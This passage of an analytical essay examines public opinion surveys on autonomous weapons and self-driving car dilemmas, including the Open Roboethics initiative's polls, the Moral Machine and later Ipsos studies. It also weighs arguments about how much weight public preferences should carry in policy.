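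Carpenter objected on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that every scenario gave respondents a reason to like the weapons. None mentioned civilian deaths, malfunctions or a greater likelihood of war, the worries her own respondents had volunteered. An experimenter who described robots slaughtering civilians could have increased opposition instead. In her view, Horowitz had measured when people will set moral concerns aside for practical benefits, rather than what their conscience tells them. She preferred his plain question, on which 48% were opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. She added that 50% remained strongly opposed even after reading the favourable scenarios, but that is hard to reconcile with the 48% opposed without them.

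Horowitz (2016) replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, where he admitted that he had no scenario in which the weapons performed worse than others. Because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, Horowitz wanted to know whether favorable information could change their minds, and he expected unfavorable information to increase the opposition. He also denied that a plain question is neutral. He argued that someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, and that most people have thought so little about the subject that their answers may not reflect a real opinion. He added that governments and campaigners will supply context in a political debate anyway.

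Carpenter is right that Horowitz's experiment pushed opinion in only one direction, so it cannot show where opinion would settle after a fair debate. But it does show that opinion moves. Brookings found the same kind of movement when it asked American internet users about AI for warfare in general. Support for developing the technology rose from 30% to 45% when the question specified that adversaries were already developing it.

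### Millar and Moon's test, applied to ORi

In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, ORi members Millar and Moon distinguished questions about a technology from questions about one use of it. "Should your government develop autonomous weapons?" is about the technology. Adding "to guard against terrorism" makes it about a use, and people can then answer based on their views on terrorism. To show how little the weapon matters in such a question, Millar and Moon replaced it with "phased cyclotrons". Someone who doesn't know what a phased cyclotron is can still favour using one against terrorists. The *Washington Post* had run a report headed "The American Public Loves Drones", based on a poll about strikes on terrorist suspects. Millar and Moon thought the poll showed enthusiasm for eliminating terrorist suspects rather than for drones.

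Millar and Moon named two other hazards, emotional priming and human-like framing. In one experiment they cite, people who had watched a bully beat up a teenager then demanded harsher punishment for an unrelated case of negligence. Similarly, a poll question that mentions terrorists might make respondents angry enough to approve of any weapon. On framing, the researcher Kate Darling found that people hesitated longer before smashing a small robot with a mallet if they had heard a story about its life. A question that presents a weapon as a protector of troops might make respondents feel some of the same sympathy for it. Both effects are still conjectural in weapons polls, and Millar and Moon say both still need to be tested.

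Plain questions also have a weakness, because people who know nothing about the technology may picture the Terminator. Millar and Moon propose adding a short neutral description, or mentioning a use that only this technology could have. They therefore accepted the part of Horowitz's design that presented the weapon as more effective than every alternative, since that is at least a fact about the weapon.

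Millar and Moon then judged ORi's 2015 survey, which Moon had led and Millar had helped to analyse. They found no obvious problems with the first two questions, which compared autonomous with remotely operated weapons and came before anything that might influence the answers. This seems fair, and the comparison also addresses Horowitz's complaint about people who dislike all weapons. But questions four and five listed value-laden reasons for supporting and rejecting the weapons, and they always preceded question six, which asked whether anyone should develop or use them. Millar and Moon conceded that the reasons could have influenced the final answers and ideally should have come last.

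The Open Roboethics initiative chose this order to see whether considering the reasons changed people's minds. But it had not asked anyone question six beforehand, so it had no earlier answers for comparison. It did randomise which list of reasons came first, so it could have got some idea of their influence by comparing people who had just read the case against the weapons with people who had just read the case for them. The report does not include this comparison.

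Millar and Moon did not discuss question three, which produced ORi's most quotable figure. It began "If certain types of LAWS are to be internationally banned" (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems) and asked which types respondents felt most strongly should be included. They could pick air, sea or land weapons, all of them, or none. The 67% who picked all of them had not first said whether they wanted a ban, and there was no "not sure" option. ORi's summary nonetheless reported that a majority indicated all types "should be internationally banned", and Robohub went further with the headline *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* (2015).

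Question six made no such supposition, so it offers a check. In that question, 56% said that nobody should develop or use the weapons. The totals imply that at least 75 of the 915 people who completed all six questions wanted every type banned from development and use in question three, but did not choose the answer that ruled out both in question six. The 56% is the safer figure for outright opposition, even though question six came after the lists of reasons.

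The 85% against offensive use is the sum of three answers to question six. Adding them is legitimate because each rules out offensive use. But one of the three is that countries should develop the weapons and never use them, and people who chose it were not expressing a view about offensive use in particular.

### Later surveys and experiments

Larger polls with better samples have since found similar levels of opposition. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose …* (2019) reports on a survey of 18,795 adults in late 2018 for Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban. Of these adults, 61% opposed using the weapons in war, 22% were in favour and 17% were unsure. The samples matched the population reasonably well in 16 of the countries; in the others, including China, India and Mexico, they represented richer people with internet access. Ipsos repeated the poll in 28 countries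 two years later, and Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* reported 62% opposed and 21% in favour.

ORi's sample was much worse than Ipsos's, but its result was close. Five countries supplied most of ORi's respondents. Weighting the 2018 Ipsos figures for those countries by how many respondents each supplied to ORi gives about 60% opposed, compared with ORi's 56%. The questions differed, so errors may have cancelled out. Still, there is no sign that volunteers recruited through a roboethics group were far more hostile to autonomous weapons than other people.

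Ipsos also asked opponents what concerned them. In 2018, 66% said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 54% that the weapons would be unaccountable and 45% that they would be subject to technical failures. These answers do not show whether people would change their minds about a weapon that made fewer mistakes than a human operator. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment on 999 Americans in June 2022, partly tested this. Participants read about a United Nations force preparing to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village, and chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. With no further information, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. This result looks far more lopsided than the response to ORi's comparable question, in which 71% preferred remotely operated weapons to autonomous ones, but ORi also let people say that they were unsure or did not care who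 made the decision.

The researchers told other participants how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents. When the risks were equal, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled. When the remote-controlled drone was modestly riskier, the odds rose another tenfold. Starting from 7%, those ratios imply that roughly 13% chose the autonomous drone in the first case and 60% in the second. Widening the gap in risk further had no clear effect, so a sizeable minority still wanted a human to decide even if more civilians would die. Telling people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no detectable difference either, although unaccountability is one of the most common objections in the Ipsos polls.

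A separate group of 300 people estimated the risks themselves. On average, they put the chance of misidentifying a target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the other drone. These estimates bear on the dispute between Carpenter and Horowitz because people who answer a plain question already assume that the autonomous weapon makes more mistakes. Much of the opposition they express therefore depends on that belief. Engineers might one day disprove it, or a government might merely claim that they had.

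Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal* (2026), studied support for autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, varying the information about targeting risks and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to the risks, and overall support was highest in China. The identity of the enemy had no significant effect. This is some evidence against Millar and Moon's worry that the word "terrorist" inflates support, though an aggressive state may make people just as angry.

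In the broadest recent study, *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had Ipsos survey 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention, on a scale of 1 to 7. The last use was rated lowest in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89.

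Ipsos had found 54% of Britons and 72% of Germans opposed to autonomous weapons in 2018, but the wording of the two surveys differs too much to conclude that opinion has softened since the invasion of Ukraine. The 2018 poll asked about using the weapons in war and mentioned that the United Nations was reviewing their moral implications, while Jungherr and colleagues asked about a "defense system". In ORi's survey, too, some people accepted autonomous weapons only for defence. Jungherr and colleagues also measured whether people objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. This objection had almost no bearing on support for the six uses taken together, but it clearly lowered support for the fully autonomous weapon. The researchers expect the link would have been stronger for a weapon built for attack.

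## How much weight public opinion should carry, and what ORi left behind

Even a poll with a perfect sample and fair wording would leave open what a government or a carmaker should do with the result. They might program machines to do what most people prefer. They might weigh the answers against ethical principles and expert advice. Or they might use the result only to predict how people will react to rules chosen for other reasons.

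Few people argue outright that machines should obey public opinion, but engineers have designed systems that do. ORi's elevator robot always did what its survey ranked highest. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a far larger system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), using 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, or about 14 per person. Their software uses these choices to estimate how much each person cares about each trait of the possible victims, then averages the estimates over everyone. A car would then pick the outcome that scores highest on the average.

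Some members of the Moral Machine team worked on that system, but the team as a whole asks for less. Awad and colleagues want policymakers to be "at least cognizant" of public morality, which they say need not be the main arbiter of policy. Jean-François Bonnefon, a member of the team, was blunter in Libération's *Voitures autonomes* (2017). He wrote that the aim was to anticipate shifts in opinion and measure the risks they carry, not to press lawmakers into following them.

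### Reasons to ask the public

The team makes a practical argument that however carefully ethicists choose a car's rules, their work is useless if people find the rules so repugnant that they refuse to buy the car or share a road with it. An advantage of this argument is that it doesn't assume the public is right. But knowing what the public wants is harder to separate from obeying it than the team suggests, because a manufacturer that expects to lose customers has a strong incentive to give them what they want.

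In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) defend consulting the public. They argue that in a democracy, public support for a policy is a reason to adopt it, though other reasons can outweigh it. They also doubt that experts can do without the public's judgments, since ethical theories disagree. Utilitarians would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, some of their opponents would refuse, and a strict egalitarian might flip a coin to give all six an equal chance. Ethical theories also rest partly on intuitions about cases like this, so counting only philosophers' intuitions may lead to "the tyranny of the unusual few".

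Consulting the public about weapons also has a legal argument behind it, which Moon presented to diplomats in Geneva in November 2015. Robohub's *Open Roboethics initiative delivers statement to United Nations CCW* (2015) gives her text. She acknowledged that a single survey cannot measure the "public conscience" of the Martens Clause, but argued that governments cannot meet the clause's requirement without listening to the public. This modest case for consultation leaves open how a government should distinguish conscience from fear or from loyalty to its own troops. Carpenter and Horowitz were arguing about much the same question a few months later.

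### Objections and replies

The oldest objection is that the majority can be wrong. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) illustrates it with a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average came very close. Those guesses scattered around an actual weight, but an average of moral judgments can't be checked against a measurement, and in parts of Europe it would endorse discrimination against Roma. Savulescu and colleagues agree that a preference for saving one's own ethnic group should not count, however strong it is. The philosopher John Harris went further in *The Immoral Machine* (2019), attacking the whole idea of discovering public morality and programming cars to match. A letter to *Nature* by Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) took a similar position in its title, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*.

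The best reply is the one about the unusual few. Rejecting the public's judgments does not show which judgments are correct, and wide agreement that survives scrutiny is at least some evidence that a judgment is right. I think this defends consulting the public but not obeying it, since someone has to scrutinise the public's judgments and be free to reject them.

A second worry is that majorities override minorities. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyzed what happens when software averages people's preferences, as Noothigattu and colleagues proposed. Their simplified model has two groups, and everyone within each group agrees. Each group's preferences are represented by an arrow whose direction shows how much the group cares about each trait. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. They disagree on half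 of all dilemmas at 90 degrees and on five sixths at 150 degrees.

The average is a third arrow lying between them, closer to the majority's. The minority's share of the disputed cases is the fraction of the angle that the average arrow has turned towards it. For a minority of 30%, the model gives:

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas they disagree about | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
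| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

So the minority gets less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the disagreement deepens. It also grows if people exaggerate their views to pull the average their way. Whenever this exaggeration leads to a stable outcome in which each side sticks to one answer, the majority wins every dispute.

An ordinary majority vote on each dilemma would also give this minority nothing, and averaging is gentler than that when people answer honestly. But averaging does not give groups influence in proportion to their numbers, although it looks like a compromise that does. Picking a person at random and following that person's preferences would give the minority its 30% and leave nobody a reason to lie, but it could also hand the decision to a bigot. Feffer and colleagues conclude that people who disagree need to deliberate, and that no formula for combining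 their answers can replace this.

Lazar and Klein (2018), in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, also want deliberation, but for different reasons. Machines should follow our best judgments, and clicks on an online quiz record what people think before they have engaged their judgment. Democracy also involves debate, in which citizens justify their choices to each other. The fact that most people would have clicked the same option does not justify what a car does, just as a human driver could not excuse a death by citing a poll.

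This objection is much stronger against the Moral Machine than against the N-Reasons survey, which made respondents give reasons. Savulescu and colleagues answer it by adding citizens' juries, small groups that discuss a question at length before policymakers take it up. Juries have their own sampling problem, because they are small and people have to agree to attend.

The last objection is that crash dilemmas have little to do with driving. In the Moral Machine, it is certain who everyone is and who will die. Lazar and Klein ask how a real car should weigh a 10% chance of killing a child against a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. To minimise expected harm, the car should take the risk to the child only if the child's death counts as less than five times as bad as the pensioner's. The Moral Machine's results contain no such ratio, because a click does not record how strongly anyone feels.

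In *Why the Moral Machine is a Monster*, Jaques (2019) argues that the Moral Machine's questions are wrong and that their framing ensures bad answers. ORi's Jason Millar led the discussion of her paper at the We Robot conference that year.

Awad and colleagues reply that people need to agree beforehand on how to handle these crashes, however rare they are. This is a fair answer about rarity. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) even treats rarity as a reason for concern, because a system that learns from examples will have seen very few crashes. But Awad and colleagues have no real answer about uncertainty. They concede that their assumption of perfect knowledge is technologically unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the project manageable.

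### Germany's ban on distinctions by age

These positions lead to different conclusions about an actual rule. In 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published a code for automated driving. Its ninth rule forbids "any distinction based on personal features", including age, in an unavoidable accident. Visitors to the Moral Machine, however, strongly favoured sparing the young.

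A government that followed the Moral Machine results would have to drop the rule and let cars favour women, athletes and executives, as the average visitor did. Awad and colleagues do not ask for this. They write that policymakers may refuse to give children special status, but should be ready to explain why and to face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child. Harris would give the preference no weight.

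Savulescu and colleagues propose the most detailed procedure. Policymakers first discard survey answers that depend on people's mood or on irrelevant changes of wording, or that come from an unrepresentative group. They then compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories, letting a preference influence policy if several theories support it and rejecting it if most theories do. The preference for sparing women fails this test, because utilitarians have no reason to care about a victim's sex, and people who did not know which sex they would be would want an equal chance of being spared.

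Age is harder because the theories disagree about it. Utilitarians would usually save the young, who have more life ahead of them, and people choosing rules without knowing how old they would be would plausibly do the same. Kantians would treat everyone equally, as does the German code. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe" for preferences that divide the theories.

They may not need one here, because the age result should have been questioned more at the screening stage. They judged the Moral Machine data robust, partly because thousands of people from every demographic group took part and people gave the same answers to pictures and written descriptions. But a large sample does not correct for self-selection, and most of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment when it was an option. A preference that depends this much on the available answers is a poor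 basis for policy, whether or not the theories support it.

German lawmakers kept the ban. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act requires the accident-avoidance system of a driverless car to put human life above everything else. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The European Commission included a similar ban in its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Because the evidence on age is conflicting, these laws do not clearly contradict public opinion.

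The code did leave open whether manufacturers may program cars to sacrifice a few people to save more. The public's preference for saving more people holds up under different question formats, and both utilitarians and people who did not know which victim they would be have reason to share it. If consulting the public ever changes crash rules, it will most likely be on this question.

### What came of ORi's polls

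ORi's clearest success in reaching governments came on 13 November 2015, when Moon addressed the annual meeting of countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. She presented the 2015 survey, including the overstated figure for support for a ban. The countries then decided to hold an informal meeting of experts in April 2016, as they had in 2015. Nothing connects ORi's figures to that decision, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had already brought the subject to the forum.

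The polls were also cited in print, sometimes by ORi's own members. Millar cited the Tunnel Problem results in his later academic writing. Quartz's *Should your driverless car kill you to save a child?* makes his argument about paternalism and supports it with "a recent poll", apparently ORi's. The dilemma itself spread further than the polls. *The Tunnel Problem*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog, credits Millar with inventing it and discusses his analogy with medicine. This is evidence of interest in Millar's philosophy rather than in the opinions of Robohub's readers.

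ORi asked its question two years before the Moral Machine, and Azim Shariff, who co-wrote the Moral Machine paper, had moved to UBC, where ORi began, by the time the results came out. Neither fact shows that ORi influenced the Moral Machine. The 32 references in the main text of the *Nature* article include no work by ORi. For earlier research on whose lives people would save, Awad and colleagues cite their own 2016 study and papers by psychologists and economists from 2007 to 2010. They may still have known of ORi, but a claim of influence would need better evidence than the dates.

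The same caution applies to AI developers who now ask the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, much as N-Reasons respondents had voted on each other's reasons. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people worldwide with its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, and made some changes. Driving researchers have also gone back to training machines on people's preferences. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) had two people compare pairs of simulated crash decisions and trained a driving agent on their choices. That was even fewer raters than for ORi's elevator robot. The raters liked self-sacrifice, and in about half of the scenarios the agent chose it over minimising casualties. The paper presents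 its problem as one that Bonnefon and colleagues demonstrated in 2016. All this work resembles ORi's in some way, but the resemblance is not evidence that it grew out of ORi's work.

### Surveys for the Korean government's transport institute

ORi continued polling after 2016, this time for the Korea Transport Institute, an official research agency that advises the South Korean government on transport policy. The agency paid for the work out of a four-year government grant. The first survey, reported in Open Roboethics Institute's *Changing Roles and Responsibilities* (2020), covered 1,252 people in the United States and 500 in South Korea. Women made up about half of each sample, so both were much more evenly balanced than the Tunnel Problem poll.

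This time the survey asked whether drivers should be able to override automatic safety features even if this made a collision more likely, rather than asking respondents to choose a victim. For emergency braking, 49% of Americans and 36% of Koreans said drivers should be able to. Another question asked whether an owner who writes a fix for a security flaw in his car should be allowed to put it online for others to install. Among Koreans, 46% would allow this, while 48% of Americans would not.

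Regulators face these decisions, and the questions are the best that ORi asked about cars. The comparison between countries is less reliable, because each institute ran the survey in its own territory and the Korean version was a translation. Some of the differences may therefore come from recruitment or wording. According to the report, a majority of Americans wanted drivers to be able to take over, but support on the four override questions ranged from 44% to 49%.

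Two more surveys followed. ORi also interviewed licensed drivers in Canada and delivered the results in December 2018 as the *ORI-KOTI Qualitative Study 2018*. According to the Open Roboethics Institute's *Public Opinion Surveys on Self-Driving Cars*, the survey results "will support policy development" in South Korea. A government agency valued this kind of research enough to fund it for years, but the quoted statement only describes the purpose of the work. Showing that it influenced policy would require finding a Korean rule that drew on the answers.

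### From polls to toolkits and roundtables

Meanwhile, ORi was shifting its focus from the public to the people who build AI systems. Its members launched a consultancy, Generation R, which in 2017 assessed the ethics of a predictive algorithm for the BC Safety Authority, a regulator of technical equipment in British Columbia. This work led to the Foresight into AI Ethics toolkit, a method for finding ethical problems in AI projects, which ORi has offered for free since 2019. A version for healthcare followed.

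ORi also helped to run competitions in which teams designed the behaviour of a household robot. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) reports that seven teams attempted the first one and only one finished. The imaginary household had a mother who was a police officer, a teenage daughter with a boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The finished design, which won by default, treated the robot as an extension of the mother, so it would not bring the boyfriend a drink unless she asked. Eleven judges assessed the design and readers could comment through a poll, which left the public reviewing the robot's behaviour rather than choosing it, as they had before. The second competition, in 2022, drew five entries from three countries, according to Open Roboethics Institute's *Community Roundtable* and other posts on its blog.

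Moon's career took her closer to government. NEXT Canada's *Ajung Moon* lists her as a former senior adviser to the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation and a member of Canada's Advisory Council on AI. When the government founded the council in 2019, Research Money's *Agrafioti and Bengio to chair new Advisory Council on AI* identified her as director of ORi. As of August 2026, she was not on the official list of members, *Member biographies*, kept by Canada's industry department, ISED. The appointments show that officials respected her, presumably in part for her work at ORi, though she is also a roboticist with her own research record. They don't show what advice she gave or whether anyone took it.

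ORi is still active. Moon directed it for ten years, until 2022, and remains an adviser. Shalaleh Rismani is now executive director. The Open Roboethics Institute has set up student discussion groups at three Canadian universities. In 2024 and 2025 it held roundtables with the Canadian Robotics Council on how robots affect workers. Rismani, Moon and colleagues sent their conclusions to the government in *How Canada Should Navigate the Tension Between Jobs and AI-Driven Automation* (2026). They recommend training workers as "automation stewards", who would represent their colleagues before a company chooses its robots. They found that companies mostly consult workers after the decision, if at all.

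On 25 February 2026 ORi invited people without technical training to another roundtable, this time to prepare submissions to the People's Consultation on AI. According to ICLMG (2026), a Canadian civil liberties coalition, 160 civil society organisations had launched this consultation because they thought the government's 30-day exercise the previous autumn was inadequate. Participants in the roundtable could raise their own concerns and work on the text together, which they could not do in any ORi poll.
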